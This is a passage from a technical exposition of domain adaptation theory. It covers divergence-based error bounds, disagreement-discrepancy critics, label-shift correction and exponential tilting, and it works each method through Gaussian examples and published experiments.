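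Strictly, the domain classifier should come from HΔH, not H, and the difference can be large. Suppose H consists of thresholds, the source inputs come from N(0,1), and the target inputs have the same mean but twice the standard deviation. The probabilities that the two domains assign to one side of a threshold differ by at most 0.161. But two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the best interval gives a difference of 0.323. Training also rarely finds the best domain classifier, since that problem is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Both problems lower the estimate. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a lower bound on the divergence, while the theorem needs an upper bound.

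The guarantee also includes a correction for finite samples, which grows with the richness of H. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, using linear classifiers on 1,600 word features to separate positive from negative reviews. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, the correction at 95% confidence would be about 9.7, even though the error cannot exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers and left the correction out.

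With clothing reviews as the target, sources at a greater estimated distance still gave higher target error, although for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half. The theory also suggested how to combine source labels with a few target labels. For values close to those in this task, it implies that the learner should ignore the source data, however much there is, once it has more than about 3,130 target labels. The test errors followed the predicted pattern.

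### The term that needs target labels

No amount of unlabelled data reveals λ. In target D, where only the labels are swapped, the discrepancy is zero, just as it would be if nothing had changed. But λ is 1 in target D, because every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, and only 0.317 if nothing has changed. (A later section gives the proof that a guarantee needs both a small discrepancy and a small joint error.)

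Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating λ requires estimating the target error of h\*, and anyone with enough target labels to do that wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they argue that λ is negligible because a single classifier that weights positive words positively and negative words negatively should work for any product. This is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about language that the unlabelled reviews cannot confirm.

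A richer class can make λ smaller, but it also has more pairs of classifiers, which can make the discrepancy larger. If the class is flexible enough to draw any boundary, the discrepancy is close to its maximum whenever the inputs barely overlap, and the bound loses the advantage it had on the even and odd numbers. The assumption is therefore easiest to defend for a restricted class that still contains a good classifier for both domains.

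Later work replaced the HΔH-divergence with many other distances, but most of the resulting bounds still contain the unknown term. In their survey, Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of learning bounds and mark 16 as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

### Other losses, and label noise counted once

The HΔH-divergence compares yes-or-no answers. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended it to regression and other losses by measuring how far apart two predictions are instead of whether they differ:

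disc = max |Eₛ[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))] − Eₜ[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))]|

again over all pairs in H. With the 0–1 loss this is exactly d/2. With squared loss and straight lines of bounded size, the difference between two predictions is itself a line, so the discrepancy depends only on the mean and variance of the inputs. A source with inputs from N(0,1) and a target whose inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability then have a discrepancy of zero, although the source gives those two values zero probability. Mohri, in the lecture slides *Domain Adaptation*, shows the opposite extreme. With squared loss and functions built from a Gaussian kernel, which can approximate any continuous function, the discrepancy is zero only if the two input distributions are identical.

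Mansour and colleagues also replaced λ. Let hₛ\* be the best classifier in H on the source and hₜ\* the best on the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₜ(hₜ\*) + Dₛ(h, hₛ\*) + disc + Dₛ(hₛ\*, hₜ\*)

where D now stands for the average loss between two predictions. The proof is as short as before. The triangle inequality gives Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₜ(hₜ\*) + Dₜ(h, hₜ\*), the discrepancy moves the last term to the source, and a second triangle inequality routes it through hₛ\*. Squared loss doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so this theorem does not cover it, and Mansour and colleagues treat it separately.

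The main gain is in how the bound handles label noise. Suppose the target is identical to the source. The source rule is then the best possible on both, with an unavoidable error of 0.159. λ includes this error twice, once for each domain, and Rₛ(h) includes it again, for a total of 0.476. The version with the two best classifiers includes it only once. The discrepancy and both disagreements are zero, so the bound is 0.159, which equals the actual target error.

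However, the new bound isn't always smaller. It grows with how often the best source and target classifiers disagree, even if the choice between them hardly affects the error. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0,1] in both domains, and source labels are 1 above 0.5 and 0 below. The target is the same except that between 0.5 and 0.9, 51% of inputs have label 0. The best target threshold is then 0.9, with a target error of 0.196, but the source threshold of 0.5 has a target error of only 0.204. For the source threshold, the bound with λ is exactly 0.204, because that threshold is also the best compromise. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.596, because the two thresholds disagree on 40% of inputs.

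If the best source classifier makes no errors on the source, the bound with λ is never the larger of the two. If the labels are noisy and the best source and target classifiers coincide, the other bound is smaller. This is why Mansour and colleagues call them incomparable. Computing either bound exactly requires target labels, since the learner knows neither λ nor hₜ\* without them.

On target C, the best target threshold is 1, with an error of 0.159. The source rule disagrees with it on 23.9% of source inputs, and the bound comes to about 0.64. That is better than 0.776 but still more than twice the true error. Mohri's slides refine the theorem by using the smaller of the disagreements on source and target inputs, and by letting any two classifiers replace the best ones. The two disagreements are equal on target C, so the first change has no effect there. The second lowers the bound to 0.503,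 but only by setting both comparison classifiers equal to the source rule, which makes the bound the target error itself plus the discrepancy.

### Using the discrepancy to choose weights

The discrepancy can also guide training. Mansour and colleagues weight the source examples to minimize the discrepancy, with respect to H, between the weighted source and the target, which doesn't require estimating a density. For thresholds on a line, if no target input lies to the left of the first source input, each source input's weight is the share of target inputs that lie between it and the next source input. With source inputs at 1, 2 and 4 and target inputs at 1.5, 2.2, 2.5, 3 and 4.1, the weights are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5.

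Reweighting cannot fill gaps in the source data, however. In this example, 60% of the target inputs lie between 2 and 4, where there are no source inputs, so no choice of weights can bring the discrepancy below 0.6.

For kernel methods with a penalty on rough functions, Mansour and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee. At any input, the loss after training on the source differs from the loss after training on the target by at most a constant times √(disc/α), where α is the weight of the penalty. This bound supports minimising the discrepancy and contains no joint error. But the theorem requires the two labelling functions to agree on the source sample and the target function to be in H, which reintroduces much of what the discrepancy approach was meant to avoid. A further result for squared loss relaxes both conditions but adds a term for how far the two labelling functions are from a common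 function in H.

### Target A: a large discrepancy and perfect transfer

On target A, the source rule is still the best possible classifier, with an error of only 6.0%. Yet 85.4% of target inputs lie above 0.95, compared with 27.3% of source inputs, so the discrepancy is 0.580. With a joint error of 0.219, the bound is

0.159 + 0.580 + 0.219 = 0.958

A learner who relied on this figure would reject a classifier that is as good as any in H. If the inputs moved further, to N(5,1), the bound would be about 1.28, even though the source rule would make almost no mistakes.

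A small discrepancy and a small joint error are therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The inputs of target A moved to a region where the classes are easier to separate, but the bound still rises because the divergence measures only where inputs fall, not their labels. When there is good reason to believe in covariate shift, it is the better assumption in a case like this one, because it directly implies that the source rule stays optimal, which no version of the discrepancy bound can show.

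### Fixing one of the two classifiers

The HΔH-divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers in H, so it is the same for a carefully trained network as for one with random weights, as Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*. They instead fix one member of the pair as h, the classifier under study, and take the maximum over the other. The resulting divergence is never larger, because it is a maximum over fewer pairs. It can still be estimated from unlabelled inputs, though this takes additional work with more than two classes.

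In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) replace the worst-case disagreement between classifiers with an average. Their learner outputs a weighted vote over many classifiers, and their divergence is the difference between the voters' average disagreement on source inputs and on target inputs. This divergence can be far smaller than the worst-case one. For a vote that gives equal weight to the thresholds 0 and 1 on target C, average disagreement is the same in both domains, so the divergence is zero instead of 0.242. Estimating the remaining term in the bound still requires labels from both domains. For more local versions of the discrepancy, *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that a learner in the standard setting cannot estimate even the discrepancy itself.

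Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, go furthest in replacing the joint error with something a learner can compute. For a trained classifier h and another classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, h′) = Dₜ(h, h′) − Dₛ(h, h′)

If h′ were the true labelling function, Δ would be exactly the amount by which the error of h rises from source to target. The learner doesn't know the true function, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. They then assume that the true labels are no worse for h than this critic:

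Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + Δ(h, critic)

On target C with one-sided thresholds, the worst critic always predicts 0. It disagrees with the source rule on 50.0% of source inputs and 73.9% of target inputs, a difference of 0.239. Adding this to 0.159 gives a bound of about 0.397 when the terms are summed before rounding. This is the most useful of the three figures for target C, whose true error is 0.261.

The following table gives all three bounds for the source rule.

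| Target | Discrepancy | Joint error λ | Bound with λ | Bound with best classifiers | Bound with critic | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.317 | 0.476 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| A | 0.580 | 0.219 | 0.958 | 0.641 | 0.636 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.604 | 0.432 | 0.159 |
| C | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.776 | 0.639 | 0.397 | 0.261 |
| D | 0 | 1.000 | 1.159 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.841 |

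The critic's bound is wrong on target D. The inputs there haven't changed, so every critic has a disagreement discrepancy of zero, but the true error has risen by 0.682. The first two bounds hold only because they include terms that nobody can compute without target labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend it by arguing that a trained network's features are good enough for a simple function of them to label both domains accurately. If every simple function that fits the source labels implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labelling function. Like the small joint error for Amazon reviews, this is a judgement about the task, but across many image datasets and training methods their bound held in nearly every case and stayed informative even where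 accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few failures all involved one kind of learned features. Earlier methods for predicting target accuracy were right on average but too optimistic when the true accuracy was low.

The correction for finite samples is also much smaller than in the classical theorem, because it covers only one critic instead of every pair of hypotheses in H. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, the correction is about 0.027, however many parameters the network has.

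### Training the critic

If training finds a critic with too little disagreement, the bound is too low and may be false. Training cannot maximise the number of disagreements directly, because that number changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore minimise a smooth surrogate that combines the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards agreement on the source, with a second loss that rewards disagreement on the target.

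Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025) that this surrogate and a similar one by Ginsberg and colleagues are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, minimising either surrogate can fail to maximise the true disagreement discrepancy.

The critic should disagree with h on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, because it gains more on the target than it loses on the source. When an input is only somewhat more common in the target, though, the training losses can pull the critic towards agreement. Suppose there are ten classes and the critic is undecided among all of them. Cross-entropy pulls it towards agreement with a strength of 0.9, and Rosenfeld and Garg's second loss pushes it away with a strength of 0.5, each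 multiplied by the input's density in the corresponding domain. The critic therefore moves towards agreement whenever the source density is more than 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the target density. With two classes, both strengths are 0.5 and the problem disappears.

Marchant and colleagues propose a different second loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the class h chose. They repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger disagreement in almost 80% of them. Its advantage grew when they altered target images to make the bound fail. They also used it to detect harmful shifts in heart disease data with five levels of severity. With ten target patients, the chance of ranking a shifted sample above an unshifted one rose from 82% to 91%.

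They present the new surrogate as consistent for any number of classes, but there seems to be a gap. The loss constrains only p, not how the critic divides the remaining probability. For example, if there are three classes and an input's source and target densities are in the ratio 45 to 55, the critic should disagree with h, and the surrogate is smallest at p = 0.45. A critic that gives the other two classes 0.275 each reaches that minimum but still chooses the same class as h. The improvement in the experiments was also only partial. When Marchant and colleagues asked for high confidence, the bounds from both losses failed more often than the stated confidence allowed.

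## Parametric shift: the change follows a known form

Suppose the faulty instrument in target C adds 100 to every input instead of 1. Source and target then have practically no inputs in common, so importance weights are useless, and the discrepancy is almost 1. The source rule predicts class 1 for everything and is wrong half the time. But if we know that the instrument adds some constant, we can estimate it by subtracting the average source input from the average target input. With 1,000 inputs from each domain, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. Moving the boundary by the estimated amount reduces the error to 15.9%, the lowest any classifier can reach, and a mistake of 0.06 in the constant adds only about 0.05 percentage points.

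This is parametric shift at its best, with one number linking two domains that look nothing alike, even though the labelling rule has changed. But the practitioner has to know the form of the change without seeing any target labels. The forms in use differ in how much they allow to change, and label shift allows the least.

### Label shift: only the class shares change

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model trained to recognise pneumonia in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably higher still, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare underpredicts it when it becomes more common.

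Their method for finding the true rate needs only a fixed classifier, whose prediction for x is ŷ. The prediction depends on nothing but x, and under label shift x has the same distribution within a class in both domains. The classifier therefore makes the same mistakes at the same rates within each class, so pₜ(ŷ|y) = pₛ(ŷ|y). Adding up over the classes gives

pₜ(ŷ=i) = Σⱼ pₛ(ŷ=i | y=j) · pₜ(y=j)

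The learner can count the left side on unlabelled target inputs and estimate the first factor on the right from held-out source data. Only the target's class shares are unknown, and there are as many equations as classes. In matrix form, let wⱼ = pₜ(y=j)/pₛ(y=j) be the weight for class j, C the confusion matrix with entries pₛ(ŷ=i, y=j), and μ the list of prediction shares on the target. Then

μ = C w, and so w = C⁻¹ μ

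With two classes, this comes down to a single fraction:

pₜ(y=1) = (predicted-positive rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the two-Gaussian example, the source rule predicts 1 for 84.1% of class 1 and 15.9% of class 0. On target B it predicts 1 for 77.3% of inputs, so the share of class 1 is

(0.773 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.9

This gives the class weights of 1.8 and 0.2 that target B requires, and retraining with them lowers the error from 15.9% to 7.0%. The same fraction applies to the pneumonia model. If the model catches 60% of cases and had as many false alarms as missed cases in August, a 5% flag rate in January implies a true rate of about 8.3%.

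The confusion matrix has to be invertible, but the classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts 1 at different rates for the two classes. A weak classifier makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 target inputs and exact source rates, the source rule estimates the class share on target B with a standard error of about 0.02. A classifier that predicts 1 for 55% of class 1 and 45% of class 0 would have a standard error of about 0.16, because the fraction divides by 0.10 instead of 0.68. Lipton and colleagues proved a general bound in which the squared error of the weights grows with one over the square of the smallest singular value of C. The bound does not include the number of input variables, so the method suits images as well as short patient records.

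In practice, they train the classifier on half of the source data and compute the confusion matrix on the other half. If the matrix is too close to singular, they leave the weights at 1. The solution can contain negative weights, usually for classes that are rare in the target. They set these to zero because a negative weight would reward the learner for getting that class wrong. If the classifier never predicts a rare class, using its predicted probabilities instead of its decisions can make the matrix invertible again.

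As the data grew in tests on handwritten digits, this method estimated the weights more accurately than an older one that matches the whole input distribution with kernels. The older method also became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples. Lipton and colleagues simulated the shift in all their experiments by resampling the classes, so label shift was guaranteed to hold. The results show that the estimator works well when the assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

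Label shift fits best where a cause becomes more or less common but keeps its effects, as in an outbreak of a familiar disease. It also fits when a model's builders balance the classes for training but the real population is unbalanced. It cannot represent a change in what a class looks like, as when a new strain leaves different marks on an X-ray.

The estimated class shares can also be wrong when the target contains a class that is missing from the source. Suppose 20% of target inputs come from a new disease distributed as N(3,1), and the two old classes make up 40% each. The source rule predicts 1 for 60% of the inputs, so the fraction above gives class 1 a share of 65% instead of the actual 40%.

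### Location-scale change within classes

Zhang and colleagues proposed a wider form in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). The class shares may change, and the inputs within each class may also move and stretch:

target inputs of class y have the same distribution as a(y)·x + b(y), where x is a source input of class y

The scale a(y) and the location b(y) are unknown and can differ between classes. With a = 1 and b = 0, this is label shift. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) lets a(y) be any invertible matrix, so that features can mix. With 100 features, the matrix version takes 10,100 parameters per class, compared with 200 for moving and stretching each feature separately. The paper also derives the efficient influence function for the target risk under this condition. This function determines how precise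 an estimate of that risk can be in large samples.

Remote sensing is a natural use for this form. When a satellite photographs the same crops in brighter light or with a newer sensor, the brightness and contrast recorded for each crop change, which correspond to changes in location and scale. Crops reflect light differently, so each may need its own values for these two changes.

To fit the model, the learner transforms the source inputs and weights the classes until the result matches the target inputs. It minimises

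‖ Eₛ[w(y) ψ(a(y)x + b(y))] − Eₜ[ψ(x)] ‖²

where ψ(x) is a long list of features computed by a kernel, rich enough that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. The first average needs source labels and the second needs only target inputs. Afterwards, the learner trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed and weighted source data.

Target C is the simplest case, with a = 1 and b = 1 for both classes. Moving the source data by 1 puts the boundary at 1 and lowers the error from 26.1% to 15.9%. But if each class has its own b, there are two perfect fits. The learner can move both classes up by 1, or it can move class 1 down by 1 and class 0 up by 3, which exchanges the two peaks. (A later section covers the conditions that rule out such duplicates.)

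*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a penalty that grows with the squares of a − 1 and b. On target C, the penalty is lower for the first fit, which is correct, because its squared moves add up to 2, compared with 10 for the second. On target D, the penalty is lowest for no change, although class 1 actually moved down by 2 and class 0 moved up by 2.

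Gong and colleagues consider the original model restrictive because it requires every feature to follow the form, even though many features are noisy or do not match after any stretch and move. They look for a smaller number of linear combinations of the features that do follow it, and they also reward combinations that retain information about the label. In a simulation with ten features, they stretched and moved five features separately for each class, changed two by mixing them together, and left three alone. The original method did poorly because it could not match the two mixed features. When allowed more than four combinations, the new method did better than one that uses only unchanged combinations, because it could also use the five stretched and moved features.

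The results on real data were similar. Gong and colleagues tested nine transfers between collections of object photographs from Amazon, a webcam, a better camera and the Caltech-256 dataset. Their method was more accurate than the original on all nine. The original method beat a classifier with no adaptation on seven. But on the transfer from Caltech-256 to the better camera, it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 49.0%, while the new method raised it to 59.2%.

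The largest gains came in locating a device inside a building from the strength of the WiFi signals it received, using training data from a different device. The assumed form has a physical basis here, since two receivers of different sensitivity plausibly report the same signal with a different scale and offset. In one hallway, a model without adaptation placed 49.4% of test points within three metres of their true position, compared with 77.4% for the original location-scale method and 87.7% for the selective one. However, Gong and colleagues tuned the settings on a very small part of the test domain, which would normally require a few target labels.

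Stretching and moving a peak always leaves one peak, so this form cannot represent a class that splits in two. This could happen if the target hospital uses two scanners with different settings. Suppose a class with inputs from N(0,1) becomes an equal mixture of N(−3,1) and N(3,1). A location-scale fit that matches the mean and variance gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. Its density is highest at 0, where it is 28 times the true density.

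In *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift*, Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021) replace the formula a(y)x + b(y) with a neural network trained to map source features to target features. Generalized target shift is a change in both the class shares and the inputs within classes. Many networks could produce the same target distribution, so they look for an optimal transport map, which minimizes the total movement of the data under a chosen measure. When inputs lie on a line and movement is measured by squared distance, this map keeps the inputs in order. On target C, it adds 1 to each input, which is correct, but on target D, it leaves every input where it is. The network is much more flexible than a formula with two numbers per feature, but the method still assumes that the real change moved the data as little as possible.

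*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* mentions another way to improve the match between classes. The learner can provisionally label target inputs with its current classifier, then use those labels to compare the two domains class by class. This helps only if most of the provisional labels are right.

### The exponential tilt

Location-scale models move the source data. The exponential tilt of Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, leaves the data in place and changes how much each example counts. The model is

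log [pₜ(x, y=k) / pₛ(x, y=k)] = αₖ + θₖ·T(x)

where T(x) is a list of features that the learner chooses, and each class k has its own intercept αₖ and slopes θₖ. The weight for a source example (x, y) is therefore exp(α_y + θ_y·T(x)).

Subtracting the equation for class 0 from the one for class 1 shows what happens to the labelling rule. The densities of x cancel, which leaves

log [pₜ(1|x) / pₜ(0|x)] = log [pₛ(1|x) / pₛ(0|x)] + (α₁ − α₀) + (θ₁ − θ₀)·T(x)

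So the target log-odds are the source log-odds plus a term that is linear in the chosen features. Under label shift the slopes are zero, so the added term is a constant (log 9 for target B).

Target C also fits this form, with T(x) = x. Dividing N(2,1) by N(1,1) gives a log ratio of x − 1.5 for class 1, and dividing N(0,1) by N(−1,1) gives x + 0.5 for class 0. The slopes are equal and the intercept for class 1 is lower by 2, so the target log-odds are 2x − 2 and the boundary is at 1, as before.

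Maity and colleagues describe the tilt as an extension of covariate shift as well. That is true only if T(x) contains the right features. Under covariate shift, the two classes have the same intercept and slopes, and the log of the density ratio must be linear in T(x). For target A this log ratio is

log 2 + x − 1.5 − log(1 + e^(−2x))

which is not linear in x. Adding log(1 + e^(−2x)) to the list of features would bring target A into the model, but nobody would think of adding it without already knowing the answer.

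#### Fitting by distribution matching

The learner never sees pₜ(x, y), but it does see target inputs. Summing the model over the classes gives

pₜ(x) = pₛ(x) · Σₖ pₛ(k|x) exp(αₖ + θₖ·T(x))

Maity and colleagues choose the parameters that bring the right side closest to the observed target inputs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The density pₛ(x) contains no unknown parameters and drops out, so the learner can maximise

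Eₜ[log Σₖ pₛ(k|x) exp(αₖ + θₖ·T(x))] − log Eₛ[exp(α_y + θ_y·T(x))]

The first term rewards parameters that give high density to the target inputs. The second keeps the learner from simply making every weight larger, because the weights must average 1 on the source. The method needs only a source classifier with good probabilities pₛ(k|x), which is much easier to train than a model of the inputs. On one bird dataset, 100 passes of the optimisation took about 12 seconds.

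If no single loss exceeds 1, the estimated target risk is off by at most the average absolute error of the weights, apart from sampling error. For example, weights that are wrong by 0.05 on average can shift an estimated error rate by up to five percentage points.

#### What the experiments found

Maity and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Of the 4,795 source images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the hardest target, every bird is on the unusual background, so the useful source images are those in the last two groups, which make up 5% of the source. The learner doesn't know which images belong to which group. When they used features from a pretrained network as T(x), the 10% of source images with the largest weights included just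 over 80% of the useful ones.

They also used the weights to choose among 120 trained models. Models that did well on ordinary source validation data tended to do badly on the hardest target, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between the two accuracies. Weighting the validation data raised the correlation to 0.75 and the selected model's accuracy from 61.6% to 74.1%. However, when the target contained both kinds of bird but only land backgrounds, the model chosen with the weights had 81.9% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for ordinary validation and 87.1% for the confidence-based method of Garg and colleagues.

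A second test used BREEDS, in which source and target contain different subtypes of the same 30 classes. For example, the fruit class contains strawberries and pineapples in the source, and acorns and corn in the target. Maity and colleagues mixed a small share of labelled target images into the source, because the tilt requires some overlap between source and target. Training with tilt weights then did better than both unweighted training and training on the added target images alone. Even without the added images, it did slightly better than unweighted training. This may be because the pretrained features of acorns are somewhat similar to those of some source fruit.

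The main limitation of the tilt is that, like any weighting method, it cannot represent target inputs in a region where the source has none. As under covariate shift, the weights become too uneven to be useful long before overlap fails completely. If an instrument adds b to inputs with unit variance in each class, the mean squared weight is e^(b²). For target C this is 2.7, which gives 1,000 source examples an effective sample size of about 370. For b = 3 it is about 8,100, and the effective sample size falls below one. A location-scale model can fit a shift of b = 3 as easily as one of b = 1.

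The tilt therefore works best when every kind of example in the target also appears in the source, but in very different proportions. The learner doesn't need to know which example belongs to which kind, as long as T(x) separates the kinds.

#### Selection that depends on the label

*Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (Maity, 2025) applies the same model to missing data. It treats the source and target as one dataset in which the target records have no labels. Under covariate shift, the probability that a label is missing depends only on x. The tilt allows this probability to depend on the label too.

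This covers the doctor from the earlier example, who tested 80% of the sick patients and 40% of the healthy ones. The odds of sickness are 1 to 2 among those tested and 1 to 12 among the rest, so the log-odds differ by log 6. If the doctor tests at the same two rates for every kind of record, the difference is the same everywhere and label shift is enough. If the doctor pays more attention to the appearance of older patients, the difference grows with age. A tilt with age in T(x) can represent that if the growth is linear.

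### Tilting only on group features

Cheng and colleagues assume that symptoms are stable within each combination of group and class, so they can restrict the tilt to the features x₁ that define a group, such as age or sex. The weight becomes exp(α_y + β_y·x₁). The tilt no longer includes X-rays and biomarkers, so there are far fewer parameters to estimate.

One of their examples is a model that learns to distinguish cows from camels in photographs where the cows usually stand on grass and the camels on sand. Suppose the two animals are equally common in the source, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. In the target, each animal is equally likely to be on grass or sand. Cows and camels are still equally common, so a label-shift correction would change nothing. The group tilt gives a weight of 5 to cows on sand and camels on grass, and 0.56 to the others. These weights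 lower the log-odds of a cow by log 9 on grass and raise them by log 9 on sand, exactly cancelling the evidence that the source model took from the background.

With one yes-or-no group feature and two classes, there are four combinations, and the four parameters can give each of them any weight. The exponential form therefore adds no assumption. The only risk is that the other features may not be stable within each combination. For age measured in years, the form does add an assumption, because it requires the log of the weight to change by the same amount with every year.

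Cheng and colleagues fit the model in two steps. They first estimate g(x), the probability of class 1 in the source, by logistic regression. The ratio of target to source density at x is then

r(x) = (1 − g(x)) exp(α₀ + β₀·x₁) + g(x) exp(α₁ + β₁·x₁)

If the sample contains ρ target inputs for every source input, an input x comes from the source with probability 1/(1 + ρ r(x)). The second step is to choose the α and β that best predict which domain each input came from. The method outperforms existing alternatives in simulations where the mix of groups changes, and also on a semi-synthetic version of Waterbirds.

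### Restricting the family of distributions

All three forms so far start from the source distribution and describe how it changes. Another approach is to assume that both domains belong to one restricted family of distributions. *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama and Storkey, 2006) applies this assumption to regression, using a mixture model. Its procedure estimates the densities and the regression function together, so the source and target densities don't have to be known beforehand. Earlier methods for covariate shift are special cases of this procedure, which reveals their unstated assumptions.

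A simple mixture for two domains assumes that both contain the same hidden groups in different proportions:

p(x, y) = Σₘ πₘ pₘ(x) pₘ(y|x)

Each group m has its own input distribution pₘ(x) and labelling rule pₘ(y|x), which are the same in every domain, and only the group proportions πₘ change. This is covariate shift if all the groups have the same labelling rule, and label shift if each group consists of a single class. Otherwise the overall labelling rule changes with the proportions, because they affect how likely a given x is to come from each group.

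For example, every patient at the clinic in the section on covariate shift has the risk factor z. Suppose the source hospital recorded z but the clinic did not. The learner can estimate the distribution of inputs and the labelling rule for each group from source data, so only the proportion of clinic patients with z is unknown. The source rule predicts class 1 for 77.3% of people with z and 22.7% of people without it. It predicts class 1 for 77.3% of the clinic's patients, so they must all have z. The learner then uses the labelling rule for people with z, which puts the boundary at −1.10.

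With more groups, the usual fitting procedure is expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess at the proportions and computes the probability that each target input came from each group. Averaging each group's probabilities over the target inputs gives the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the guesses stop changing. If the source data don't record the groups, the learner must also estimate the groups, which usually means assuming a shape for each one, such as a normal distribution. The model suits populations made up of a few stable groups, but it cannot represent a group missing from the source or a change within a group.

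An assumed shape can link domains that share no inputs. A learner who assumes that each class is normally distributed can find the two peaks in the target and use the source only to label them. But the result depends on details of the shape that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the learner assumes two equally common classes with variance 1, as in the source, but a noisier instrument has doubled the variance within each class. The class means are still 1 and −1, so the overall variance of the target inputs is 3. The learner attributes 1 to noise and the other 2 to the distance between the classes, and therefore places the means at 1.41 and −1.41. The boundary correctly stays at 0, but the learner expects an error of 7.9% when the actual error is 24.0%.

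### What happens when the form is wrong

Every fitting procedure in this section chooses the parameters that bring the modelled target inputs as close as possible to the real ones. If the assumed form is correct and the parameters are identifiable, the match is exact in large samples and the labels are also correct. A procedure that assumes the wrong form still returns a best match, but it misrepresents the change as one of the assumed form.

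The two simplest corrections show how much damage this can do. One assumes label shift and estimates the class shares from the source rule's confusion matrix. The other assumes an instrument has added the same constant to all inputs, and estimates that constant from the means. The table gives the error rate on each target with unlimited data.

| Target | Source rule | After label-shift correction | After common-constant correction | Lowest possible |
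|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 6.8% | 43.8% | 6.0% |
| B | 15.9% | 7.0% | 38.2% | 7.0% |
| C | 26.1% | 40.4% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| D | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Each correction is perfect on the target it was made for, but worse than no correction on the other target. On target C, the source rule predicts class 1 for 73.9% of inputs because the instrument reads too high. The learner that assumes label shift can only attribute this to class 1 becoming more common, so it estimates the class's share at 85% instead of 50%. It moves the boundary down to −0.87, when it should have moved it up to 1. On target B, the average input has risen from 0 to 0.8 because class 1 really is more common. The other learner attributes the rise to the instrument and moves the boundary up to 0.8, when it should have moved it down to −1.10.

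More data makes the estimates more precise but no closer to the truth. A confidence interval for the class share on target C would shrink around 85%. That figure also depends on the classifier. Computing the confusion matrix with a cut-off at −1 gives an estimate of 88%, and a cut-off at 1 gives 100%. On target B, where label shift holds, all three cut-offs give 90%.

On target A, the label-shift method estimates class 1's share at 120%, which is impossible. The weight for class 0 is therefore negative, the learner sets it to zero, and the resulting classifier predicts class 1 for everything. This misclassifies only the 6.8% of the target that belongs to class 0. Someone who checked the estimate would see that something was wrong, but software that automatically sets negative weights to zero would hide the problem.

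A more flexible form is wrong less often. A tilt with T(x) = x contains both target B and target C, so it doesn't force the learner to choose between a change in prevalence and a faulty instrument. But the added flexibility also allows the learner to fit false explanations. Maity and colleagues showed this with two input variables. The centre of class 1 moves from (−δ, −2) in the source to (δ, −2) in the target, and the centre of class 0 moves from (δ, 2) to (−δ, 2). Only the first variable changes, so the ideal choice is T(x) = x₁. Tilting on both variables is also correct, since the slopes for x₂ can be zero, but it gave lower accuracy and improved on unweighted training only when δ was small.

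A tilt on both variables can also move class 1 straight up to (−δ, 2), where class 0 now is, and class 0 straight down. This reproduces the target inputs perfectly but swaps the labels. A tilt on x₁ alone cannot do this because it cannot change x₂. In this experiment, the learner had to know before fitting that x₂ had stayed the same.

Maity pairs the tilt with doubly robust estimators, which combine the weights with a prediction of the quantity of interest, and shows that these estimators remain valid under certain misspecifications of the tilt. In simulations, they were also more stable than weighting alone.

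## Target inputs the source does not cover

Suppose a hospital has labelled records only for patients aged 40 to 50, and a second hospital wants to use the resulting model on patients aged 75 to 85. Covariate shift assumes that an 80-year-old has the same risk at both hospitals. But the first hospital has no labels for 80-year-olds, so this assumption doesn't determine what that risk is. Predicting it requires a further assumption about how risk in the labelled age range relates to risk at older ages.

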